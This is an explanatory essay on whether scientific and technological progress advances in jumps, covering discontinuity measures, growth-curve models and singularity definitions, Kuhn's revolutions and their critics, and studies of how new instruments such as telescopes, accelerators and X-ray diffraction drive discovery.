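# Whether scientific and technological progress comes in jumps, and what that means for singularity scenarios

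## What counts as a jump, and what a singularity is

Scientific and technological progress is growth in what people know about nature and in what they can make and do. Historians, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether it moves in sudden jumps, often after a new instrument or device appears, or is gradual and only looks sudden from a distance. A related idea, the technological singularity, is a proposed period of change so fast that nobody living before it could foresee life after it.

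The two remaining questions are whether progress comes in jumps, and whether a singularity would need much faster growth of scientific knowledge or only of technical capability. Technical capability means what people or machines can make or do, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Answering one question does not answer the other, because runaway growth can be smooth and a jump may not lead to further growth.

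### Science and technology

The aim of science is to understand nature, and the aim of technology is to be able to make and do things. Each contributes to the other, and either can come first. Science came first with nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine anyone developing them by tinkering with gunpowder. In 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarding uranium with neutrons yields much lighter elements. Within weeks, physicists explained the result as fission, and engineers exploded the first bomb in 1945.

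With the steam engine, the technology advanced before the general theory did. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics followed around 1850. Newcomen's design owed something to seventeenth-century work on air pressure, but engineers improved the engine for more than a century without a theory of how efficient it could become. A chart of engine power over that century would show a much steeper rise than a chart of the theory of heat.

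### Steps and changes of rate

A discontinuity is an advance far above what the earlier trend predicted. Its size is usually measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a search for abrupt advances in the history of technology by the research group AI Impacts, counts an invention that adds 200 units to a quantity growing by two units a year as a hundred years of progress at once. It calls a discontinuity robust when the earlier trend was so clear that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point. When the data are sparse or irregular, an apparent discontinuity may only reflect uncertainty about the earlier trend.

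This measure gives almost no information when something appears for the first time. The number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* therefore excludes such cases from its count (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work).

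A step up raises the level once, and growth may then continue at its old pace. A change in growth rate may have little effect on the level at first but a large effect later. AI Impacts estimated that book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years from shortly after it. Over two centuries, the older rate multiplies output by a little under four and the newer one by about 25. Land speed records changed rate with hardly any step. They rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year just before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards, yet no record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records.

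Sometimes a technology jumps ahead of its trend and also starts improving faster. Superconductors, for example, carry current without resistance when cold enough, and researchers have long looked for ones that work at higher temperatures. A copper-oxide compound found in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend, and around the same time the record temperature began to rise by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. The faster rate matters more for singularity scenarios because it adds to the lead every year, while even a large jump adds to it only once.

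### The shapes of growth

How fast something grows often depends on how much of it there already is. The researcher Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a simple equation for this:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = gX^{\varphi}$$

Here $X$ is the level reached, $g$ is a constant and $\varphi$ is the strength of the feedback from the level to the speed. If $\varphi$ is 0, the speed never changes and growth is linear. If $\varphi$ is 1, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If $\varphi$ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest such curve is the hyperbola $X = C/(t_s - t)$, where $\varphi$ is 2, $C$ is a constant and $t_s$ is the date of infinity.

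An S-curve needs a ceiling $K$. In the logistic equation, $dX/dt = r(K-X)X$, growth is nearly exponential while $X$ is small and slows toward zero as $X$ approaches $K$.

The table gives invented figures for the four shapes, all of which start at 10 and reach 12 after a decade. The S-curve has a ceiling of 20, so it starts the decade halfway up, just as its growth begins to slow.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | S-shaped | Hyperbolic |
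|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 14 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 15 |
| 30 | 16 | 17.3 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 40 | 18 | 20.7 | 16.7 | 30 |
| 50 | 20 | 24.9 | 17.7 | 60 |
| 60 | 22 | 29.9 | 18.4 | no finite value |

After 20 years the four columns still differ by at most about one unit, and with ordinary measurement error nobody could tell which curve they were on. By year 50 the hyperbola is three times as high as the straight line. Its first doubling takes 30 years, the second 15 and the third seven and a half.

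A simple test for a hyperbola is to plot one divided by the quantity, which should give a straight line. In the last column the reciprocals are 6/60, 5/60, 4/60 and so on, which fall in a straight line to zero at year 60. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, applied this test to world population and found an approximately straight line for most of the period from 1700 to 2000. If extended, the line would reach zero in 2030, which corresponds to an infinite population. In his fits to earlier data, population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE and then somewhat faster than exponentially. The speed of growth then quadrupled around 1693, which he attributes to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels.

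In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of human population covering some two thousand years, and predicted that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The curve held up fairly well for a while. Accounts differ on when population fell behind it: Sandberg gives 1970, IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) gives about 1993, and Yakovenko sees the bend in his own curve after 2000. The dates presumably differ in part because the fitted curves do. No population can be infinite, but Sandberg argues that an infinity in a growth equation is no reason to discard the equation. It marks the point where factors outside the model take over, much as the infinities in theories of gravity mark the limits of those theories.

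### Why the answer depends on the question

Whether an advance was a jump depends on what one measures, and no single measure is the correct one. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the previous trend in energy released per weight of explosive. They were not clearly an improvement in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence on that is weak. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight things one could measure about cotton gins, the machines that strip the seeds from cotton, ranging from output per minute in a laboratory to injuries among workers. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds of cotton per person per day, but AI Impacts tentatively doubts that it was a large jump in cost.

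Whether a rise looks like a jump also depends on the time scale of the data. The figures for book production come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years, so a rise spread over several decades shows up as one high point. With yearly figures the same rise might look like a slope. Progress can also be continuous and still pass through its stages quickly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* reproduces a passage in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts that AI powerful enough to produce, say, 50% growth in GDP will come before AI that can produce 100%, probably with years between the two. The essay adds that the gap of years is not part of the definition of continuous progress.

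Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the trend one assumes beforehand. Suppose an observer in year 40 of the table knows only the hyperbolic column and draws a straight line from its first figure to its latest. The line rises by half a unit a year, so the move from 30 to 60 over the next decade counts as sixty years of progress in ten. If the observer assumes exponential growth, the same move counts as about 25 years. On the hyperbola it is ten years of progress in ten years, so it is not a jump.

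The number of jumps in ship size depends on the trend one expects. AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities of ten years or more in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest line-of-battle ships between 1637 and 1876, assuming linear or exponential growth. It also found a hyperbola on which there are none. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, was roughly 400 years ahead of its time when judged against the Royal Navy trend, but switching to the hyperbola reduces that lead to 11 or 13 years.

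People also see breaks in smooth curves. According to *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015), a hyperbola looks as if it has a slow part and a fast part, and this has led to many misreadings of population and economic history. Someone reading the last column of the table, for example, might look for a major event in year 40. The paper does find a real break in the population record, but places it between about 500 BC and AD 500, while Yakovenko places his at 1693. The two dates differ by more than a thousand years, although both come from specialists who accept hyperbolic growth and use the same reciprocal plot.

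AI Impacts handles the problem by convention, treating a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. It recognises a new, faster trend only from its third point, so two fast advances in a row count as discontinuities and a third at the same pace does not. Other rules would give other counts, but jumps are not purely a matter of taste. A curve chosen after the fact can fit almost any acceleration, so finding a smooth curve through the data proves little. The better test is whether anyone could have defended that curve before the new point arrived, and the group tries to apply this test when it judges robustness.

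### What people mean by a singularity

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use, often several of them in the same author. Four matter most here.

Accelerating change is exponential or faster growth of technology, with accompanying economic growth and social change. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known proponent. Self-improving technology is a narrower idea, in which progress speeds up because better technology makes the next technology quicker to develop. In an intelligence explosion, an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, intelligent machines design better ones, and each generation speeds up the next. At the prediction horizon, which Sandberg associates with the writer Vernor Vinge, change becomes so rapid, or the new intelligences so far beyond ours, that people cannot predict the future from what they now know.

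The other five are the emergence of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the midpoint of an S-curve, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time. Few people, if any, think the last is plausible, so the common objection that a singularity must involve an impossible infinity fails.

A singularity does not require a discontinuity. Kurzweil's acceleration is a smooth curve. AI Impacts points out that even an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a jump, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, although it might feel much like one to humans. Sandberg describes a singularity with no acceleration, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level, attracts little notice, and then crosses the fairly narrow range of human ability.

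None of the nine definitions mentions science. They concern technology, intelligence, complexity and the economy. Infinite progress could in principle include scientific progress, since that definition doesn't specify a field. The word "knowledge" appears in the prediction horizon definition, but it refers to the limited knowledge of the forecasters. The summary by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) in *Singularity Hypotheses* doesn't mention science either. It describes accelerating progress in technologies such as AI, robotics and genetic engineering, leading to an event or phase that radically changes human civilisation.

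In the models behind these definitions, science often slows growth. Sandberg notes that if there are only so many useful facts about nature to find, each new one becomes harder to discover and knowledge follows an S-curve, though other kinds of value might keep growing. He also cites Rescher's law, under which the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows with the logarithm of cumulative investment, so exponentially growing investment yields only linear progress. And he reports David LePoire's attempt to fit an S-curve to the history of physics, which put the midpoint at 1925. If the singularity is defined as the midpoint, the one in physics happened about a century ago. That result is somewhat suspect because LePoire plotted the fraction of each subfield's results that physicists had completed by a given date, and any such fraction of a finished list must level off at one.

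In other models in the overview, knowledge drives growth. In the economist Michael Kremer's model, a larger population produces new technology faster, technology supports a larger population, and both reach infinity at a finite date. But the model uses a single variable, $A$, for both technology and knowledge, so neither can grow without the other. It therefore can't show whether the explosion needs a better understanding of nature or only better machines.

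## Ideas or instruments as the cause of scientific revolutions, 1962 to 2012

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that long periods of steady work alternate with breaks in which scientists give up part of what they believed. His account differs from growth models such as Kremer's, which treat knowledge as a single quantity that rises smoothly. In the fifty years after Kuhn's book, historians, philosophers and physicists argued about how deep these breaks are and whether new ideas or new instruments cause them.

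### Kuhn's cycle

According to Kuhn, a field becomes a mature science when its members accept a few solved problems as models of good research. He called these models paradigms, though he also used the word for the whole framework of theory, methods and standards around them. Students learn a paradigm by working through its standard problems. Physics students, for example, learn what "force" means by calculating with it. Scientists then spend their careers extending the paradigm to new cases and making its predictions more precise. Kuhn called this work normal science, in which scientists solve puzzles and do not look for surprises.

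Surprises, which Kuhn called anomalies, still occur because a precise theory makes it obvious when a result doesn't fit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) explains, he thought every paradigm faces some anomalies at all times, so they don't usually cause alarm. A crisis begins when the best researchers have failed for a long time to resolve them, and their colleagues start to take rival theories seriously. The revolution comes when one rival draws a dominant group of leading researchers away from the old paradigm. They adopt new standard problems and methods, and normal science resumes.

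Kuhn called revolutions non-cumulative because the new paradigm replaces at least part of the old one instead of adding to it. Some problems that the old theory seemed to solve become unsolved again. Words such as "mass" change meaning, so supporters of the old and new paradigms partly misunderstand each other. Kuhn called such paradigms incommensurable.

His best-known example is oxygen. Chemists in the 1770s thought that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected the gas given off by heated red oxide of mercury and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual. Antoine Lavoisier also thought at first that the gas was a pure form of air, but by 1777 he had concluded that it was a separate gas, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. He had suspected since 1772 that something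 was wrong with the phlogiston theory, which prepared him to reach a conclusion that Priestley never accepted.

Kuhn described even the discovery of oxygen as gradual. He argued that it happened at some time between 1774 and about 1777, and that any more exact date is arbitrary, because a discovery includes working out what the new thing is. Lavoisier still believed that oxygen contained a "principle of acidity", an idea that chemists dropped only after 1810.

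Kuhn thought that individuals could change their minds suddenly. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of which were wrong, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people almost always took the wrong cards for normal ones. At longer exposures they became uneasy, and then most of them identified the cards correctly, sometimes quite suddenly. Even at forty times the average exposure needed to recognize normal cards, people misidentified more than 10% of the wrong ones. In *Structure*, Kuhn wrote as if whole communities switched this way too. He later acknowledged that he had confused individuals with communities.

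### Why textbooks hide revolutions

Scientists mostly remember the history of science as steady accumulation, which is odd if it has had so many revolutions. Kuhn devoted a chapter to this, "The Invisibility of Revolutions", and blamed textbooks. Because textbooks teach the current paradigm, their writers have to revise them after each revolution, and they keep only the parts of older work that look like contributions to today's problems. They present the facts and theories one at a time, so students come away thinking that scientists have always pursued the same goals and steadily added to the same body of knowledge.

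Scientists also do this to their own past. John Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at his atomic theory. All three suggest that he had long been interested in the proportions in which elements combine, but according to Kuhn, that problem seems to have occurred to him only together with its solution, when his work was nearly complete. Isaac Newton credited Galileo with discovering that a constant force of gravity makes bodies fall a distance proportional to the square of the time. Galileo had found the relation between distance and time but said nothing about a constant force.

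If Kuhn is right, a smooth textbook story is not evidence of either smooth progress or a break. Sceptics replied that Kuhn had invented the problem he then solved. The cases of Dalton and Galileo are better evidence than his general argument, because anyone can compare the later accounts with the original writings. However, both cases concern a change in the questions scientists asked, and do not show that the answers arrived unusually fast.

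### Toulmin's small revolutions

Gradualists had objected to talk of revolutions long before Kuhn. The French physicist and historian Pierre Duhem traced Newton's inverse-square law back through Robert Hooke, Johannes Kepler and Copernicus to Aristotle's idea that bodies seek the centre of the earth. The philosopher John Watkins used this example against Kuhn in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He argued that if a new paradigm takes years to build, some scientists must be thinking outside the old one during those years, so the old paradigm can't have the monopoly Kuhn claimed for it.

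Stephen Toulmin, another philosopher, had written with June Goodfield in 1961 that thoroughgoing revolutions in science were "just about out of the question". In his essay for the 1970 volume, he pointed to the many physicists whose careers ran from 1890 to 1930, spanning the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's. If the two systems were as foreign to each other as Kuhn claimed, these physicists should have reported something like a religious conversion. Instead, many could give their reasons for adopting Einstein's physics.

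Toulmin compared Kuhn to the nineteenth-century geologists who explained breaks in the fossil record by catastrophes. Georges Cuvier had proposed a few enormous ones that no natural cause could explain. To fit the evidence, Louis Agassiz had to add more and more catastrophes and make each one smaller, until they looked like ordinary geological change. Toulmin thought the same was happening to Kuhn's revolutions, which had gone from happening in a field every two hundred years or so to something that may happen in every generation. Normal and revolutionary science would then differ only in degree. He proposed treating the small revolutions as variations, a few of which scientists select and pass on, as in biological evolution.

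*More on Stephen Toulmin and Kuhn* (2018) summarises Toulmin's later, harsher account, which says that Kuhn quietly abandoned his central distinction under criticism. Kuhn denied this, and he seems to have been right about the history of his own views. His book had already counted the discoveries of X-rays and Uranus as revolutions, and it discussed revolutions that affect only one small specialty.

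Kuhn also used the geological comparison to support his own view. Geologists concluded that catastrophes have natural causes, but they also accepted that earthquakes and volcanoes are a different kind of change from erosion. Similarly, Kuhn argued, some discoveries force specialists to discard something and others do not. Lavoisier's oxygen was revolutionary because it came with a new theory of burning. The discovery of neon was not, since chemists already had the idea of an inert gas from helium, and a column for it in the periodic table. Kuhn admitted that he usually did not know the answer when people asked him whether a development was normal or revolutionary.

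The extreme cases support a distinction, and Kuhn's admission suggests that many cases lie in between. But neither man was measuring speed. Kuhn's test is whether a community had to give something up, which it can do slowly. The philosopher Brad Wray, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a revolution need not be abrupt. By 1990, Kuhn himself compared most revolutions to the formation of new species. A group of specialists drifts away from its parent field until the two no longer use key terms in the same way, and nobody can say exactly when the split occurred. Such a revolution need not appear as a discontinuity in any measured trend.

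### Galison's brick wall

Kuhn and Toulmin wrote mainly about theories, while Peter Galison, a historian of physics at Harvard, studied the laboratory. His *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* examined how twentieth-century philosophers and historians saw the relation of theory to practice. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s saw observation as a continuous foundation on which theories rose and fell. Kuhn and his allies made theory the foundation, so a break in theory also broke the continuity of observation.

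Galison's alternative, which he developed at length in *Image and Logic* (1997), has three layers: theory, experiment and instruments. Each has its own periods and breaks, and the breaks usually come at different times. He compared this arrangement to a brick wall, which is strong because the joints in one row do not line up with those in the next. Experimenters can keep the same apparatus and much the same skills when theorists change their minds, and a theory may stay as it was when a new detector replaces an old one.

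The cloud chamber, for example, shows the paths of charged particles as trails of droplets. Charles Wilson photographed the first tracks in 1911. Physicists replaced their theory of the atom with quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926 but kept using cloud chambers, and Carl Anderson discovered the positron with one in 1932. A history of cloud chambers would show no break in 1925, although a history of atomic theory would show one of the largest ever.

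This settles much of the dispute between Kuhn and Toulmin, because physics as a whole can remain continuous through a deep break in theory. The layers are not fully independent, though. Kuhn had pointed out that choosing an apparatus involves assumptions about what can happen in it. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, physicists realised that other laboratories must have been producing them for some time without knowing it. They had to repeat some finished experiments and shield familiar equipment with lead, so the breaks in the different layers did coincide for a while.

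### Dyson's count

The physicist Freeman Dyson made a bolder claim for instruments. In a talk from the 1990s, reproduced in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, he divided scientific revolutions into two kinds. In a concept-driven revolution, scientists explain old things in new ways, while in a tool-driven one they discover "new things that have to be explained". In the previous five hundred years he counted about twenty tool-driven revolutions and seven concept-driven ones, which he associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein, Freud and quantum mechanics.

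Dyson thought that Kuhn had misled a generation into believing that ideas drive all scientific revolutions. He claimed that Kuhn had based his theory on a single example, quantum mechanics, and had hardly discussed tools. This is unfair to Kuhn, who drew on Copernicus, Newton, Lavoisier and Einstein, and wrote several pages about instruments. But Kuhn mostly treated instruments as a source of fixed expectations that can delay a discovery. Priestley and Lavoisier both used a standard test for the "goodness of air", mixing two volumes of gas with one of nitric oxide and measuring what was left. The test gave nearly the same result for oxygen as for ordinary air, which misled them both. Similarly, researchers studying the products of bombarded uranium had chosen chemical tests for heavy elements, which is partly why they worked for almost five years before Hahn and Strassmann reported fission.

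Dyson often named Galison as his ally, but Dyson's claim is stronger than Galison's, because no layer in Galison's brick wall model has priority over the others.

### The telescope

Dyson's main example from astronomy is the telescope. Dutch spectacle makers had built telescopes by 1608 without a theory of how they worked. Galileo made his own in 1609 and soon reached a magnification of about 20. By the end of 1610 he had seen mountains on the Moon, four moons circling Jupiter, and Venus passing through a full set of phases like our Moon's. The phases ruled out Ptolemy's ancient system, in which Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun and so should never look nearly full from Earth.

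The phases of Venus did not show that the Earth moves, because Venus has the same phases in Tycho Brahe's system, where the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Kepler's laws and then Newton's theory of 1687 gradually won astronomers over. Friedrich Bessel published the first convincing measurement of stellar parallax only in 1838. Parallax is the small yearly shift in a star's apparent position caused by the Earth's motion.

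The revolution in astronomy took generations, although the new observations took little more than a year. The number of known moons jumped in 1610, but the accuracy of star positions did not. When Edmond Halley visited Johannes Hevelius in Danzig in 1679, he found that Hevelius's naked-eye instruments could still measure star positions about as well as telescopic sights.

### X-ray diffraction

Dyson's other main example is X-ray diffraction, which lets scientists work out how atoms are arranged in a solid. In a crystal the atoms lie in regular layers. X-rays reflected from neighbouring layers travel slightly different distances, and they reinforce each other only when the difference is a whole number of wavelengths. William Lawrence Bragg's law gives the condition:

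$$n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $d$ is the distance between layers, $\theta$ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and $n$ is a whole number. Since experimenters know the wavelength and can measure the angle, they can calculate the distance. The bases in DNA, for instance, are stacked 0.34 nanometres apart, so X-rays with a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres reflect strongly at an angle of about 13 degrees. Visible light has a wavelength over a thousand times too long to show anything so small.

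Max von Laue and his colleagues first diffracted X-rays with a crystal in 1912, and a year later Lawrence Bragg and his father were working out simple structures such as that of table salt. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, using X-ray measurements by Rosalind Franklin and others. Diffraction patterns record how strong the scattered waves are but not how they line up, so nobody could read the structure directly off the photographs. Watson and Crick built models using what chemists knew about the bases and checked them against the X-ray data.

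The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, largely agrees with Dyson about chemistry. He thinks tools matter more where the subject is complicated. Chemists can apply quantum mechanics quite directly to the simplest molecule, which has two nuclei and one electron, but they need a series of approximations for larger ones. Most of what they know about molecular structure has come from X-ray diffraction and from nuclear magnetic resonance, which probes atoms with magnetic fields and radio waves. Jogalekar also expects revolutions driven by tools to alternate with revolutions driven by ideas, in which a new theory organizes what scientists have found with the tools.

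Dyson eventually took a similar view. In *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (2012), an essay for *Science*, he concedes that science needs both new concepts and new tools, and that Kuhn and Galison differ largely in emphasis (quoted in *Kuhn and Galison*, 2019). He had partly anticipated this in his 1999 book, which traced the concepts of science to philosophy and its tools to the skilled crafts (quoted in Lewtan, *Freeman Dyson on Tool-Creation, Technology, and What Makes a Scientific Revolution*, 2012).

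### Problems with the count

Dyson gave no rule for what counts as a revolution and declined to list all the tool-driven ones, so nobody can check his figure of twenty. His figure of seven concept-driven revolutions depends heavily on how large a change must be to count. Jogalekar's concept-driven revolutions in chemistry include Lavoisier's work, Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea in 1828 and Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, none of which is on Dyson's list. Kuhn would add the wave theory of light, the dynamical theory of heat, Ampère's theory of the electric circuit and Ohm's law. These additions would double Dyson's seven to fourteen. A finer count would presumably find more tool-driven revolutions too, so the ratio could rise or fall. Alexander Krauss later counted discoveries systematically, which gave him a firmer basis for comparison.

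It is also unclear whether some revolutions were driven by concepts or by tools. Copernicus is listed under concepts and Galileo's telescope under tools, although both belong to the same change in astronomy. The discovery of the double helix counts as tool-driven because it revealed a new structure, but it also fits Dyson's definition of concept-driven because it explained heredity in a new way. X-ray diffraction, the tool behind this discovery, itself began with Laue's idea that if X-rays were waves and crystals were regular lattices, crystals should diffract X-rays.

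Even a perfect count would provide little information about speed. Forty-one years passed between Laue's experiment and the discovery of DNA's structure, and biologists needed several more to find the first protein structure. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, opened in 1971 with seven structures and passed 100,000 in 2014, most of them from X-ray diffraction. On average, the total doubled about every three years. The new tool had started a long period of fast growth in which no single year produced most of the knowledge.

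## Measuring the effect of new instruments on science, 1963 to 2026

Dyson relied on his own judgement, but other researchers have tried to measure how instruments affect science, using records of journals, accelerators, telescopes, Nobel Prizes and citations. This work began with Derek de Solla Price, who in 1948 was teaching applied mathematics at a college in Singapore. While the college built its library, he kept a set of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* from 1665 to 1850 at home, and he noticed that the stacks of volumes grew exponentially. The radio astronomer Ron Ekers (2009) tells the story in *Big and Small*, a lecture on how astronomy grew from small projects into large ones.

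### Exponential growth and its ceilings

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price reported similar curves for journals, papers and scientists, with doubling times of roughly 10 to 15 years. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, each career spans three doublings, so about seven-eighths of all the scientists who have ever lived are still at work. Price put the share at 80 to 90%, and pointed out that much the same was true in earlier generations. Scientists who feel that they are living through an unprecedented explosion may therefore be experiencing only ordinary exponential growth.

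Price knew that this growth had to end. A 15-year doubling time multiplies the number of scientists by about 100 in a century. Ekers gives a doubling time of 50 years for the population, which multiplies it by four over the same period. At those rates, scientists would eventually outnumber people.

Price thought that when growth in a field reaches a ceiling, progress may become chaotic, the field may die out, or a reorganisation or new technology may start another period of exponential growth. Ekers draws what he calls a rather simplified conclusion that every field still active today must still be growing exponentially, because the others have died. If so, the growth curves of today's fields are smooth partly because only the fields that kept growing survived. Ekers also cites the Antikythera mechanism as an example of technology going backwards. Greek craftsmen built this geared bronze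 calculator of the motions of the Moon and planets around 80 BC, and the technology then disappeared for about a thousand years.

### The Livingston chart

Particle accelerators are the standard example of growth through a series of new designs. The physicists Stanley Livingston and John Blewett plotted the energy of each design against time in a 1962 book, building on a chart that Enrico Fermi had shown in 1954. The energy reached by each design rises quickly and then levels off, and a new design takes over. A line drawn along the top of all the curves is roughly exponential. Ekers says it rises by a factor of $10^{10}$ in the sixty years from 1930, or doubles about every 1.8 years.

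The table gives approximate energies in millions of electronvolts.

| Design | Early machine | Later machine | What limited the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclotron | 0.08 (1931) | 20 (1939) | Near the speed of light, particles fall out of step with the accelerating voltage |
| Synchrocyclotron | 190 (1946) | 700 (1957) | A single magnet must cover the whole spiral path |
| Early proton synchrotron | 3,300 (1953) | 10,000 (1957) | Wide beams need huge magnets |
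| Strong-focusing synchrotron | 28,000 (1959) | 500,000 (1976) | With a stationary target, most of the energy goes into moving the debris forward |
| Collider | 2 million (early 1970s) | 100 billion (2022) | The size and cost of the ring |

The figures for colliders need a conversion. When two beams meet head-on, all their energy is available to make new particles. A single beam hitting a stationary target would need far more energy to produce the same collision, and charts of this kind usually plot that larger figure. For protons it is approximately

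$$E_{\text{fixed}} \approx \frac{E_{\text{collision}}^2}{2mc^2}$$

where $mc^2$, the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, is 0.938 billion electronvolts (GeV). The Tevatron near Chicago collided particles at 1,800 GeV in the late 1980s. The formula turns this into 1.7 million GeV, about 20 billion times the energy of the 1931 cyclotron, in line with Ekers's figure. Part of the rise on the chart therefore comes from the squaring. Collision energy itself grew exponentially too, but more slowly.

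Whether accelerator energy advanced in jumps depends on the trend one expects, as with the Royal Navy's ships. The synchrocyclotron looks like a jump compared with the levelling curve of the cyclotrons, but all the designs together follow a roughly exponential curve. That curve was not a law, and growth later fell far below it. Energy would have had to rise by a factor of several hundred thousand between the late 1980s and 2022 to keep its old pace, but the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, raised it by a factor of about 57. No design has yet replaced the large collider, and the slowdown looks like one of Price's ceilings.

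Ekers finds a similar pattern in radio telescopes, where arrays of smaller dishes took over from huge single dishes in the 1980s. His figures for telescope sensitivity do not quite agree. He gives an increase of $10^5$ since 1940 and a doubling time of three years, but that increase is fewer than 17 doublings, which would take only 50 years at that rate. His lecture came 69 years after 1940, which implies a doubling time of just over four years.

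Money and organisation also limit what instruments can do. Price described how research moves from individuals to institutes, then to national and international facilities, each of which can afford what the one before could not. Victor Hess discovered cosmic rays in 1912 with an electroscope in a balloon, whereas the search for the most energetic ones now uses the international Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina. Capability can therefore improve smoothly while its cost rises steeply, which matters for the later question of research productivity.

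### How soon discoveries follow instruments

The Livingston chart measures what machines can do but not what physicists learned from them. The astronomer Martin Harwit studied how new instruments led to discoveries in his own field in *Cosmic Discovery* (1981). As Ekers summarises it, Harwit found that most important astronomical discoveries resulted from technical innovations and usually came within five years of the new technique. The observers had often built their own instruments, and many of those who found new phenomena had trained outside astronomy.

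If this is right, a new instrument produces a burst of discoveries followed by slower progress. Ekers helped compile a table of the main discoveries in radio astronomy between 1933 and 2000. It gives some support to the idea, because discoveries that nobody was looking for were more common when a new branch of the subject was beginning.

The discovery of pulsars shows how a new instrument can lead to an unexpected finding. In 1962 and 1963 Margaret Clark, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed that the signals from some radio sources fluctuated within a second or two. Her telescope responded faster than most, and slower ones might have smoothed out the fluctuations. Antony Hewish then designed a larger telescope with an even faster response to study the effect. His student Jocelyn Bell helped build it and used it to find a signal that repeated about once a second. The signal came from a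 rapidly spinning neutron star, which neither of them had been looking for.

In *The exploration of the unknown*, Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues (2009) use this history to argue for building flexible telescopes. They also describe discoveries made long after a suitable instrument existed. George Gamow predicted the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang about twenty years before Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found it in 1965. Robert Dicke could have detected it in 1946 with a simple device he had built to measure atmospheric water vapour. Andrew McKellar had also measured one of its effects, an unexplained excitation of cyanogen molecules in space corresponding to 2.3 degrees above absolute zero, but nobody connected this with Gamow's prediction.

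Theory also delayed the discovery of radio emission from water molecules. In 1968 the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory rejected a proposal to look for it with its 140-foot telescope, because calculations suggested that the signal would be too weak. Another group found remarkably strong emission with a dish only six metres across. Kellermann and colleagues think that Dicke's equipment from the 1940s, with its 18-inch dish, could probably have detected it too.

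Harwit's claim allows for these delays, because he said "usually". But the length of a delay depends on which instrument it is measured from. It is often short when measured from the instrument that made the discovery, but for the microwave background or for water it is about twenty years when measured from the first instrument that could have made it. Both discoveries required the instrument, but somebody also had to know or guess where to point it.

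### Krauss's lists of discoveries

The largest recent attempt to measure the role of tools is by Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) covers 761 major discoveries, including all 533 that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022. The other 228 come from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. Krauss read the main publication behind each discovery and recorded the methods used.

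Krauss found that every major discovery had used a sophisticated method or instrument, and he concluded that such tools are necessary for discovery in modern science. Only 71% of the discoveries combined observation, experiment and hypothesis testing, which is how textbooks usually describe the scientific method.

*Predictable serendipity* (Krauss, 2026) covers timing and luck in over 750 major discoveries. Scientists had reported a lucky moment in about one in six cases. Krauss argues that most of this luck has an explanation, because the surprise usually came soon after somebody first used a powerful new tool, and others with the same tool could have made the same discovery. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces the origins of over 350 fields to new methods or tools. Microscopes, spectrometers, X-ray devices and statistical techniques each made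 more than ten fields possible. Krauss concludes that how fast new fields open depends mainly on how fast scientists create new tools.

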